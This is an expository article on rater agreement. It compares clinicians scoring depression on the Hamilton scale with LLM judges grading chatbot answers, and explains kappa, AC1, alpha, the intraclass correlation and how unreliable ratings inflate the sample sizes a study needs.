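# Rater agreement with anchored rubrics: LLM judges compared with clinicians using the Hamilton depression scale

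## The Hamilton scale and the LLM judge

The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression (the Hamilton scale) is a form on which a clinician scores the severity of a patient's depression, usually on 17 items and after an interview. An LLM judge is a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, prompted to grade another model's output. Clinicians and LLM judges do much the same job, which is to compare a piece of behaviour with written criteria and score it when no thermometer or answer key can supply the number.

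Critics of the Hamilton scale object that a patient's score depends too much on which clinician assigns it. Developers now use LLM judges for a great deal of grading, often with a written description of what earns each score. Whether these judges have the consistency that clinicians are said to lack depends on which kind of consistency is meant, and on whether the critics are right about clinicians.

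### Where the Hamilton scale came from

The psychiatrist Max Hamilton introduced the scale in *A rating scale for depression* (1960) to measure the severity of depression in patients already diagnosed with it. He later described its origin to Brian Barraclough in *In Conversation with Max Hamilton*. In 1953 he took a lectureship in Leeds, where a colleague asked him to help with a trial comparing two early psychiatric drugs with a placebo. "I looked at the data sheets and things went dark," Hamilton recalled. For the next trial, of a drug against anxiety, he found no suitable scale, so he wrote one. Two or three of the anxious patients in that trial then became severely depressed and responded well to electroconvulsive therapy, which set him thinking about depression. He resigned his post for a research job, where he devised the depression scale.

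Hamilton made some of his design choices with error in mind. He put the ideal length at between 10 and 20 items, because a scale that is too short loses reliability and one with 150 or more is useless in a clinic. He also distrusted all-purpose scales, because most of their items do not apply to any given patient and a rater in doubt is tempted to record something anyway.

American colleagues met the depression scale with what Hamilton called "a tremendous wave of apathy", and only one journal would take the paper. In *The Hamilton Rating Scales for Depression*, Carrozzino, Patierno and colleagues (2020) report that the paper has been cited more than 21,000 times and describe the scale as the most widely used of its kind.

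### Seventeen items and a total

Hamilton's paper listed 21 items, but he recommended scoring only the first 17. According to Carrozzino and colleagues, he considered the last four (which include paranoid and obsessional symptoms) uncommon, not part of the illness, or unrelated to its severity. A public-domain version, *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), divides the 17 as follows.

| Score range | Items |
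| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 (nine items) | Depressed mood; guilt; suicide; work and activities; retardation (slowed thought, speech and movement); agitation; psychic anxiety; somatic anxiety; hypochondriasis |
| 0 to 2 (eight items) | Early, middle and late insomnia; gastrointestinal symptoms; general bodily symptoms such as fatigue; genital symptoms such as loss of libido; weight loss; insight into being ill |

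The maximum is therefore 9 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 52. Some papers, including the fibromyalgia trial *Effectiveness of cognitive behaviour therapy for the treatment of catastrophisation*, give 50, which fits versions of the scale in which agitation also stops at 2. According to the trial's report, the shorter range is for symptoms that are harder to assess reliably. The two ranges give items unequal weight. The three insomnia items can add 6 points together, while a suicide attempt adds 4.

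According to the 2011 form, a patient usually needs a Hamilton total of 20 or more to enter an antidepressant trial, and a total of 7 or less counts as normal or in remission. Researchers estimate a drug's effect by comparing how far scores fall on the drug and on the placebo. Decades of results in Hamilton points also let them compare a new drug with older ones, which is a strong reason to keep using the scale even for people who dislike it. Small disagreements between raters can affect who enters a trial, as when one clinician scores a patient at 19 and another at 20, and variation between raters can hide a modest drug effect.

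The Hamilton scale also has more than one version. Carrozzino and colleagues describe the original as unstructured. Hamilton gave general instructions, and the interview, in his words, "depends entirely on the skill of the interviewer". Other researchers later added set questions and anchors, which are descriptions of what earns a particular score. The versions range from 6 items to 36, and *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) notes that authors rarely make clear which one they used.

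### The guilt item, and a patient who falls between two scores

The guilt item shows what anchors do and where they stop. In the 2011 form they run roughly like this:

| Score | Anchor |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No guilt |
| 1 | Self-reproach; a sense of having let people down |
| 2 | Guilty thoughts, or rumination about past mistakes or sins |
| 3 | The patient sees the illness as a punishment, or has delusions of guilt |
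| 4 | The patient hears accusing voices, or has threatening visual hallucinations |

Suppose a patient tells the clinician, "I let my sister down when she had to take the children last year. It still comes back to me, mostly at night." The first sentence matches the anchor for 1 almost word for word, but the second sounds like rumination over a past error, which earns a 2. Two careful clinicians using the same five anchors could therefore score this answer differently.

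An interview version, *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2009), gives the clinician questions to ask (whether the patient has felt to blame in the past week, in what way, and whether a lot or a little) and requires a follow-up to every affirmative answer. The rater should consider how intense and how pervasive the guilt is, and for most items should average over the week. This guidance helps, but it doesn't specify how many nights a painful memory must return to count as rumination. A team of raters could add a scoring convention, which is an agreed rule for a case that the anchors leave unclear, such as "score 2 if the thought returns on most days and the patient cannot put it aside".

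Extra text can also introduce ambiguity. The 2009 version's definition of depressed mood excludes pessimism, which the rater is supposed to score separately, but its anchor for a score of 1 on the same item includes it. Two clinicians may therefore score a pessimistic patient differently if one follows the definition and the other follows the anchor.

The items also draw on different evidence. The clinician scores guilt from what the patient reports about the week, suicide from the week's worst moment rather than its average, and retardation and agitation entirely from what the clinician sees during the interview. Because clinicians choose their own follow-up questions, they can also end up disagreeing because they gathered different information before looking at the anchors. For example, one interviewer may ask about the patient's nights while another never hears about them.

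### One grading by an LLM judge

An LLM judge usually has its evidence in writing before it starts rating. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the chatbot might answer, "Blot the stain, then dab it with a mild cleaner. Avoid harsh chemicals." Nobody can check this answer by calculation, as they could a sum, so the developer uses an LLM judge.

The judge's prompt contains the user's question, the chatbot's answer, a rubric, and instructions for formatting the reply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this type of grading, defines a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance. A holistic rubric yields a single overall score, while an analytic rubric has several criteria that the judge scores separately. By default, the software sends each criterion to the model in its own call. This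 is meant to prevent what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point influences judgment of the rest. The model returns a verdict and a rationale of a sentence or two that cites evidence from the answer, and ordinary code then combines the verdicts into a total.

The LLM judge's rationale is useful for auditing a strange result. It looks like the reasoning behind the score, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

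Developers can write one and the same criterion in quite different ways. Here is "specificity", in three invented versions, for the answer about the rug:

| Form | What the judge receives | Where the answer lands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare scale | Rate how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. | Perhaps 3, though nothing defines a 3 |
| Anchored scale | 1 = no usable step; 2 = steps but no materials; 3 = steps and materials; 4 = also amounts or times; 5 = also fitted to wool | 2 or 3, depending on whether "a mild cleaner" names a material |
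| Yes/no items | Does it name a cleaning product? Does it give an amount or a time? Does it put the steps in order? Does it deal with wool? | No on amounts, yes on order, no on wool; the product is in doubt |

When the scale has no anchors, each judge has to decide for itself what a 3 means. Anchors remove most of that freedom, leaving a borderline case much like that of the patient with the sister. With the yes/no items, the only remaining doubt is whether "a mild cleaner" counts as a product.

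How much that leftover doubt matters depends on the arithmetic. In the simplest case, Rao and Callison-Burch compute the score as the weights of the items that the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the weights:

score = (sum of weights of items met) / (sum of all weights)

If the four items about the rug have equal weight, the answer scores 1/4 or 2/4, depending on how the rater answers the product question. If the developer gives that question a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the score is 1/6 or 4/6. Splitting a criterion into yes/no items can therefore shrink or enlarge a disagreement, depending on the weights.

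The Hamilton scale is an analytic rubric whose items differ in how they define their scores. The guilt item has anchors, while somatic anxiety is close to a bare scale, since the 2011 form lists example symptoms and then offers only "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "incapacitating". Weight loss can be almost a measurement, with a loss of more than one pound in a week scoring 1 and more than two pounds scoring 2. A single figure for the reliability of anchored scoring on the Hamilton scale averages over all of these kinds of items.

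Both instruments also need a rule for missing evidence. Autorubric lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer decides whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. The Hamilton versions set the rule separately for each item. In the 2009 interview version, the clinician scores loss of libido as zero when there is too little information, while the 2011 form has a separate code for weight loss that was not assessed. That code is 3, although the highest real score on the item is 2, so including it in the total by mistake adds 3 points to the patient's depression score.

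### Three kinds of comparison

To check whether a rater is consistent, a researcher has to compare its scores with the same rater's earlier scores, other raters' scores, or a score that experts have agreed on.

Checking a rater against itself measures self-consistency. A developer can easily test an LLM judge this way by submitting the identical prompt again and seeing whether the score changes. It can change because the model normally generates text by sampling from probabilities. Clinicians are harder to test. If a clinician interviews the patient again a week later, a different score could reflect the clinician's inconsistency or a real change in the patient. Rescoring a recording of the first interview avoids that problem, but the clinician may remember the earlier score.

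Interrater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same cases. Carrozzino and colleagues report that Hamilton tested it himself by having two raters independently evaluate 10 depressed patients. In a recent psychotherapy trial, *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy*, four raters watched recordings of the same 10 interviews. Raters who watch the same recording have the same evidence, so this design tests how they score but not how they interview. For LLM judges, "different raters" can mean different models or one model given differently worded prompts. Autorubric can send every criterion to several models and report how often they agree.

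The remaining option is to compare raters with a reference score, an expert or consensus score that serves as the standard, though it is still somebody's judgement. *The synchronized trial on expectant mothers with depressive symptoms by omega-3 PUFAs* combined this with the previous check. Three raters in Japan and two in Taiwan scored a video of a person acting as a patient, and the researchers compared their scores with one another and with an expert's. Developers also compare LLM judges with human grades when these are available. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's test sets contained 1,240 chemistry exam answers that people had already marked. For another, they synthetically generated both chatbot conversations and the reference labels.

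A rater can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose experts agreed on a 2 for the patient with the sister. Two clinicians from the same clinic, where everyone learned to reserve 2 for constant rumination, both give a 1 now and again next month. Their self-consistency and interrater reliability are perfect, but their scores are wrong by the experts' standard both times. An LLM judge that answers 3 to everything would also have perfect self-consistency.

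When a developer runs one LLM judge a thousand times and gets nearly the same scores, the result shows the model's self-consistency. Disagreement between two clinicians about a patient is a matter of interrater reliability, so comparing it with the model's self-consistency unfairly favors the model. This mistake is easy to make, particularly with LLM judges. Agreement between two clinicians should instead be compared with agreement between two different LLM judges.

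Clinicians may agree closely when they use the Hamilton scale. The four raters in the psychotherapy trial reached 0.96 on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement, and Carrozzino and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with an average nearly as high. The evidence of poor agreement is stronger for single items, and for novices who work without anchors or set questions.

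## How agreement between raters is measured

The psychotherapy trial's 0.96 is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it, because different formulas can give very different results for the same scores. Researchers usually report percentage agreement, kappa, alpha or AC1 for verdicts such as pass and fail, and an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for numerical scores such as the Hamilton total.

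### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither of them reads the outputs. Most coefficients therefore take out the agreement that one would expect anyway:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

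A chance-corrected coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at the chance level, and negative when it is lower. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, the chance level is not observed directly. It is calculated from a model of how raters would distribute their verdicts if they agreed only by chance, and different models give different coefficients.

Cohen's kappa rests on the idea that each rater gives verdicts at random but keeps to their own usual pass rate. If the two pass rates are p₁ and p₂, then

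chance agreement for kappa = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The statistician Kilem Gwet started from a different idea when he devised AC1, namely that raters give random verdicts only when they are unsure how to classify a case. With q for the average of the two pass rates,

chance agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q)

This term is largest, at 0.5, when passes and fails are equally common, and it shrinks towards zero as the share of either verdict approaches 100%. For more than two categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a general formula in which each category's share of the ratings is multiplied by one minus that share, and the sum of these products is divided by the number of categories minus one.

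Suppose two LLM judges grade the same 100 outputs, most of which are good:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Judge A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Two raters each give one label to 94 of 100 outputs and a second label to the other 6. They agree on 92 outputs. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

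Now suppose the judges grade a batch in which half the outputs are bad. Both judges pass 46 outputs, both fail another 46, and they again split on 8, four each way. Agreement is still 92%, but both chance terms are now 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are both 0.84.

Both figures for the first batch are useful, although they may seem to contradict each other. The two judges will very probably give the same verdict on an output picked at random, which fits the AC1 of 0.91. For a developer who wants the judges to catch bad outputs, the kappa of 0.29 is the better warning, because at least one judge failed 10 of the outputs and both failed only 2 of those.

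Clinicians' ratings show the same pattern. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, interviewed the same patients several weeks apart and diagnosed personality disorders. One pair saw 19 patients and disagreed about one patient for dependent personality disorder and one for the obsessive-compulsive type, so agreement was 95% for each disorder. Kappa was 0.64 for the dependent type, which both raters found in one patient, and 0.88 for the obsessive-compulsive type, which both found in six. AC1 was nearly the same for both disorders (0.93 and 0.90).

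In another pair, one rater diagnosed dependent personality disorder in none of 10 patients and the other in one, which gives 90% agreement, an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of zero. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every patient the same rating and the other does not, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 that arose this way, from annotators who checked the output of an AI pipeline and found most of it correct.

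Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about whether it is a fault. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random, and Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very difficult to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. Wongpakaran and colleagues conclude that AC1 is superior, but Gwet is a coauthor. According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, Vach and Gerke stress that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model and does not fix kappa.

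Kraemer's side seems to have the stronger argument when the rare verdict is the one that matters. A batch with only a handful of bad outputs contains little evidence about whether two judges can recognise a bad output, and switching formulas doesn't add any. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the whole table of verdicts, from which anyone can compute either coefficient.

### Near misses on a scale

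On the guilt item, a 1 from one clinician and a 2 from another is a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 4. Ordinary kappa treats the two alike. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. Either choice can give the higher result. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on the automated analysis of court judgments, reports 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights for one set of counts by two annotators, as one would expect if a few of the gaps were large.

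Quadratic weights penalize small disagreements lightly, so a rater who is often slightly wrong can still have a high kappa. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested an LLM judge on their synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference score for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases, with an unweighted kappa of 0.64. On the rating scales, including one for how natural the answer sounded, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one step in 85% to 93%. The kappa for naturalness was still 0.72, because the researchers used quadratic weights for it. They warn against ranking the criteria by these figures.

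Krippendorff's alpha also starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To get the chance term, the researcher pools every rater's scores and works out how much two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ. Alpha is convenient because it works with any number of raters, with categories or numerical scores, and with missing ratings. In the two batches above it comes to about 0.29 and 0.84, practically the same as kappa, so a dominant category affects alpha too. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on the evaluation of legal document recommendations, makes this point about both coefficients. Estimates can also become less certain. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) attributes wider confidence intervals for single dimensions of chatbot safety to differences in how often raters used each category.

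### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as a sum of four parts: the overall average, the case's true distance from that average, the rater's bias (a general tendency to score high or low), and noise. The last three each have a variance, and two versions of the ICC follow:

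absolute-agreement ICC = case variance / (case variance + bias variance + noise variance)

consistency ICC = case variance / (case variance + noise variance)

Absolute agreement means that raters give the same case the same score. Consistency requires only that the score differences between cases are the same for each rater, even if one rater always scores higher.

Researchers estimate these variances from a table with one row per case and one column per rater. A common estimate of absolute agreement is ICC(2,1), in which the 2 stands for a model with raters drawn at random from a larger pool and the 1 for the reliability of a single rater's score:

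ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSC − MSE))

n is the number of cases and k is the number of raters. MSR is the mean square for rows, which reflects how much the cases differ. MSC is the mean square for columns, which reflects how much the raters' averages differ. MSE is the mean square for the remaining variation.

Take three patients and an item on a five-point scale:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
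| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Patient 3 | 3 | 5 |

The patients' means are 2, 3 and 4, which gives an MSR of 2. The raters' means are 2 and 4, which gives an MSC of 6. Differences between patients and between raters account for all the variation in the scores, so MSE is 0. ICC(2,1) is therefore 2 / (2 + (2/3) × 6) = 2/6, or 0.33. The consistency version omits the last term in the denominator, so it is 2/2, or 1.

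*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency between raters is enough to identify the highest and lowest cases, while a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. An LLM judge that scores every chatbot two points too high still ranks the best chatbot first. But if a clinician scores every patient two points too high on the Hamilton scale, a trial that requires a score of 20 will admit patients whom a colleague would score at 18 or 19.

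Harsh or lenient raters are common enough to affect agreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored language models' behaviour day by day. On the main outcome, one rater averaged 2.47 and the others between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports similar biases in LLM judges. They agreed on which models did better but used the scale differently. For the judge o4-mini on safety, the consistency ICC was 0.26 and the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.12. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both ICCs whenever there is bias, since the gap between them shows how much of the disagreement comes from that bias.

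### A narrow range of cases

Because case variance is in the numerator, an ICC depends on the patients as well as the raters. Suppose a clinician has no bias, and their random error on the Hamilton total has a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. In a mixed group of patients, ranging from well to severely ill, true scores might have a standard deviation of 6, which gives an ICC of 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. Among patients who have just qualified for a trial by scoring at least 20, the standard deviation might be 3, and the ICC drops to 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69 even though the clinician is just as accurate.

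Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, caution that a low ICC can come from cases that are too similar, or from too few cases or raters. They suggest at least 30 varied cases and three raters. Widely varied cases can also make raters seem more reliable than they will be in use. If a trial's organisers test clinicians on recordings that range from mild to very severe depression, the ICC will overstate how well the clinicians can tell the trial's own patients apart at the start. Similarly, testing an LLM judge on a mixture of terrible and excellent answers will overstate how well it can choose between two good chatbots.

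### The average of several raters

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their noise, so the average is more reliable than one rater's score. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the improvement. If one rater's reliability is R, then

reliability of the mean of k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 for psychiatrists rating chatbot answers. For the mean of three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525. Averaging makes the score more reliable without changing how much the psychiatrists agree with one another. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take the mean of 11 such raters.

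Averaging scores from several raters improves reliability less when the raters already agree well. In the study of escalating delusions, averaging four raters' scores raised the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.82 to 0.95 for the main outcome and from 0.28 to 0.61 for psychoeducation. Both increases match the Spearman-Brown formula. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for LLM judges that make the same mistakes.

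### What counts as good agreement

Landis and Koch, Fleiss, Cicchetti, Krippendorff, and Koo and Li have all attached words to ranges of these coefficients. Here is what they would call a value of 0.70:

| Scheme | Coefficient | Range containing 0.70 | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Kappa | 0.40 to 0.75 | Intermediate to good |
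| Cicchetti | ICC | 0.60 to 0.74 | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | 0.50 to 0.75 | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.67 to 0.80 | Acceptable |

These labels are conventions. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged theirs were arbitrary, and Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. The labels also should not be applied to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1. Using them with AC1 would change the label for the first batch of 100 outputs from "fair" to "almost perfect".

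Koo and Li also advise readers to apply the labels to the confidence interval rather than the single estimate. A wide interval can span several labels. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, where each judge assessed nine models, the consistency ICC for Gemini 2.5 Flash on safety was 0.38, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.87, so its reliability could be anywhere from poor to good on Koo and Li's scheme.

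### What unreliability costs

A better guide than a label is what a given reliability does to the study that depends on it. In a drug trial, noise in the ratings spreads the scores out. The average difference between drug and placebo stays the same, but it is smaller relative to the spread, and the trial needs more patients to detect it. In steps:

1. Reliability is true variance divided by observed variance, so the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by √reliability.
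2. The effect in standard deviations therefore shrinks to the true effect multiplied by √reliability.
3. The required sample size varies as 1 / (effect)², and hence as 1 / reliability.

Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the required sample by about 38%, to 0.5/0.8 of its original size. Suppose a drug's true advantage over placebo is 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 174 patients in each group with perfect ratings, about 218 if reliability is 0.8, and about 349 if it is 0.5.

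Müller and Szegedi (2002), in *Effects of Interrater Reliability of Psychopathologic Assessment on Power and Sample Size*, argue that researchers should use measured reliability in power and sample size calculations instead of assuming perfect ratings. Readers of antidepressant trials can seldom check how reliable the ratings were. Berendsen, Verdegaal and colleagues (2020), in *An old but still burning problem*, found that only eight of 179 double-blind trials published from 2000 onwards (4.5%) reported a coefficient of interrater reliability.

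The calculation covers only random error. Berendsen and colleagues mention raters who inflate scores at the start of a trial so that patients can enrol quickly, and recruiting more patients does not correct that inflation.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who uses an LLM judge to compare two chatbots. If one chatbot's answers are truly better by 0.2 standard deviations, and each chatbot answers its own random set of prompts, the developer needs about 390 answers per chatbot with a perfect judge, 490 if the judge's reliability is 0.8, and 785 if it is 0.5. The developer needs fewer answers if both chatbots get the same prompts, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out. The judge's noise does not cancel out, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

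Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade three AI research systems on 65 questions. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, and ranked the systems in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top system led the second by 0.07 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) and by 0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). The lead was statistically significant only with Claude, so a developer using one judge could have reached either conclusion, depending on the judge. More questions would reduce the noise, but if a judge consistently prefers one system's style, adding them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

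### Comparing coefficients across studies

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, point out that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which lets researchers search for the most flattering one. Even within the ICC family the spread can be large. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* lists six forms for the same expert ratings of factuality, and they run from −0.35 to 0.33. It also describes the ICC(2,1) as a measure of consistency, when it is a measure of absolute agreement, so a reader cannot always rely on the name. A few rules make comparisons safer:

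- Compare the same coefficient in the same form, with the same weights. If a study publishes its table of verdicts, recompute the coefficient from that. Quadratically weighted kappa is a partial exception, since in large samples it comes very close to the absolute-agreement ICC.
- Bring averages back to a single rater. Spearman-Brown in reverse gives R = M / (k − (k − 1)M), where M is the reliability of the mean of k raters.
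- Check the range of cases. For an ICC, multiply the standard deviation of the observed scores by √(1 − ICC) to get the typical error in points on the scale. For the two groups of Hamilton patients above, this gives 2 points both times, although the ICCs were 0.90 and 0.69. For kappa or alpha, look at how often each category occurs.
- Match the task: totals with totals, single items with single items, and raters who had the same evidence with others who did.
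- Compare confidence intervals, particularly when a study has only 10 or 20 cases.

The psychotherapy trial's 0.96 and the two judges' kappa of 0.53 do not show that clinicians are nearly twice as reliable as LLM judges, because the first figure comes from scores on a clinical scale and the second from thousands of yes/no verdicts.

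## How much clinicians disagree on the Hamilton scale

In published studies, clinicians usually agree closely on the Hamilton total. *Reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (Trajković et al., 2011) pooled reliability figures from 1960 to 2008 and found an average interrater ICC of 0.937 (95% confidence interval 0.914 to 0.954). The average kappa was 0.81 (0.72 to 0.88). Agreement tended to be higher in later publications.

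If patients' totals have a standard deviation of 6, a reliability of 0.937 means that one clinician's typical error is 6 × √(1 − 0.937), or about 1.5 points. Two clinicians' totals should then fall within about 4 points of each other for 95% of patients. A 4-point gap can decide whether somebody enters a trial, but clinicians who agree this closely are clearly applying mostly the same standard.

Agreement varies more between studies than the average suggests. Prasad, Udupa and colleagues (2009) cite earlier ICCs for the total score ranging from 0.46 to 0.99 in *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews*. According to Carrozzino and colleagues, the correlation between the two raters in Hamilton's own test was 0.84. They also object that the meta-analysis did not distinguish between versions of the scale, so its average combines ratings from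 structured interviews with ratings based only on Hamilton's minimal instructions.

Some of the highest figures also don't measure the reliability of a single clinician. The 0.96 in *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* is an ICC(2,k), the reliability of the average of the trial's four raters. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives 0.96 / (4 − 3 × 0.96), or about 0.86, for one rater. That is still good agreement, but it implies more than three times as much error variance, relative to the real differences between patients, as a single-rater reliability of 0.96 would.

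### Strong totals from weaker items

In 2004 Michael Bagby and three colleagues reviewed 70 studies of the Hamilton scale and called for its retirement. They acknowledged that agreement on the total score was mostly good, but agreement on many individual items was poor. In one study, the overall ICC was 0.92, yet two trained psychiatrists differed at least 20% of the time on psychic anxiety, agitation and retardation. On loss of libido, which is scored from 0 to 2, they were two points apart 15% of the time, meaning that one recorded no loss and the other the maximum. In another study, 13 items had coefficients below 0.50 before treatment began.

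A more recent study has the same pattern in a milder form. Le-Nguyen-Thuy, Nguyen-Dao-Uyen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability and validity of the Vietnamese version of the Hamilton D-17 scale*, had two psychiatrists separately interview 70 patients at a clinic in Ho Chi Minh City. These are some of their ICCs:

| Item | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
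| Suicide | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Psychic anxiety | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Depressed mood | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Insight | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Retardation | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Agitation | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

(The paper's abstract gives an ICC of 0.83, which doesn't match the total in its own table.)

Clinicians score retardation and agitation by observation alone, so two psychiatrists may score a patient differently if the patient fidgets with one and sits still with the other. The researchers also excluded agitated patients from the study. The remaining patients differed little in agitation, so the ICC for that item would have been low however well the psychiatrists judged it.

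The items with poor agreement differ from study to study. *Interrater reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, which tested the Dutch version, reports a kappa of 0.65 across all raters and identifies guilt and psychic anxiety as hard to judge, but guilt was among the items with the best agreement in the Vietnamese study. Trajković and colleagues report unsatisfactory reliability for loss of insight, while the Vietnamese psychiatrists reached 0.81 on that item.

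Some of this variation is probably chance. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* had experts rate a handful of simulated patients on the MADRS, a related depression scale. The items' ICCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.98, but the interval for the lowest was 0.20 to 0.96. A study this small can't reliably rank items by agreement. The Vietnamese study had enough patients to distinguish agreement on agitation from agreement on guilt, but many other studies are too small for such comparisons.

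It may seem odd that raters who disagree on items can agree on the total, but errors on different items partly cancel in the sum, while the patient's overall severity pushes most items in the same direction. Give each of k items a variance of 1, and let r be the typical interrater reliability of an item and ρ the average correlation between items. Then:

1. The items' error variances add up to k(1 − r).
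2. The variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)ρ, because correlated items reinforce each other.
3. The reliability of the total is therefore 1 − (1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Trajković and colleagues also pooled Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items go together and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Their average of 0.789 implies an average correlation between items (ρ) of about 0.18 for 17 items. With that correlation, an item reliability of 0.5 gives the total score a reliability of 0.87, and an item reliability of 0.75 gives 0.94, the meta-analysis's average. The calculation assumes that a rater's errors on different items are independent. This assumption fails if a clinician rates every item harshly, because the errors add up in the total.

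### The replies to the 2004 review

The *American Journal of Psychiatry*, which had published the review, printed several letters about it in 2005. In *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, Carroll called the review "a premature obituary". He argued that the scale covers so many symptoms because Hamilton meant it to record a patient's whole burden of illness, and that no other scale performs better.

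Carroll defends the scale's validity and its sensitivity to change, but this does not resolve the disagreement on items. He also wants the raters to be clinicians who know the patients, which works against agreement. Such a clinician may well score more accurately, but also has knowledge that a second rater meeting the patient for the first time does not have.

Corruble and Hardy, in a letter under the same heading, objected that only 13 of the 70 studies were in depressed patients, for whom Hamilton designed the scale. The mix of patients also affects agreement, though it doesn't clearly favour either side. Including patients with and without depression raises the ICC for the total score, and the Vietnamese study included 139 with depression and 44 without. On a single item, a sample in which hardly anybody has the symptom lowers the ICC.

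Hsieh and Hsieh agreed with the review's conclusion but objected to its use of Pearson's correlation to judge items. Pearson's correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Like a consistency ICC, it ignores a constant gap between raters. They recommended weighted kappa instead.

In *Dr. Bagby and Colleagues Reply*, Bagby accepted the point but argued that the reviewers had to use Pearson's correlation because all the studies had used it. He added that it probably overstates agreement between raters, so many items are likely to be worse than the review had concluded. Algebraically, a positive Pearson correlation can never be lower than the corresponding quadratically weighted kappa.

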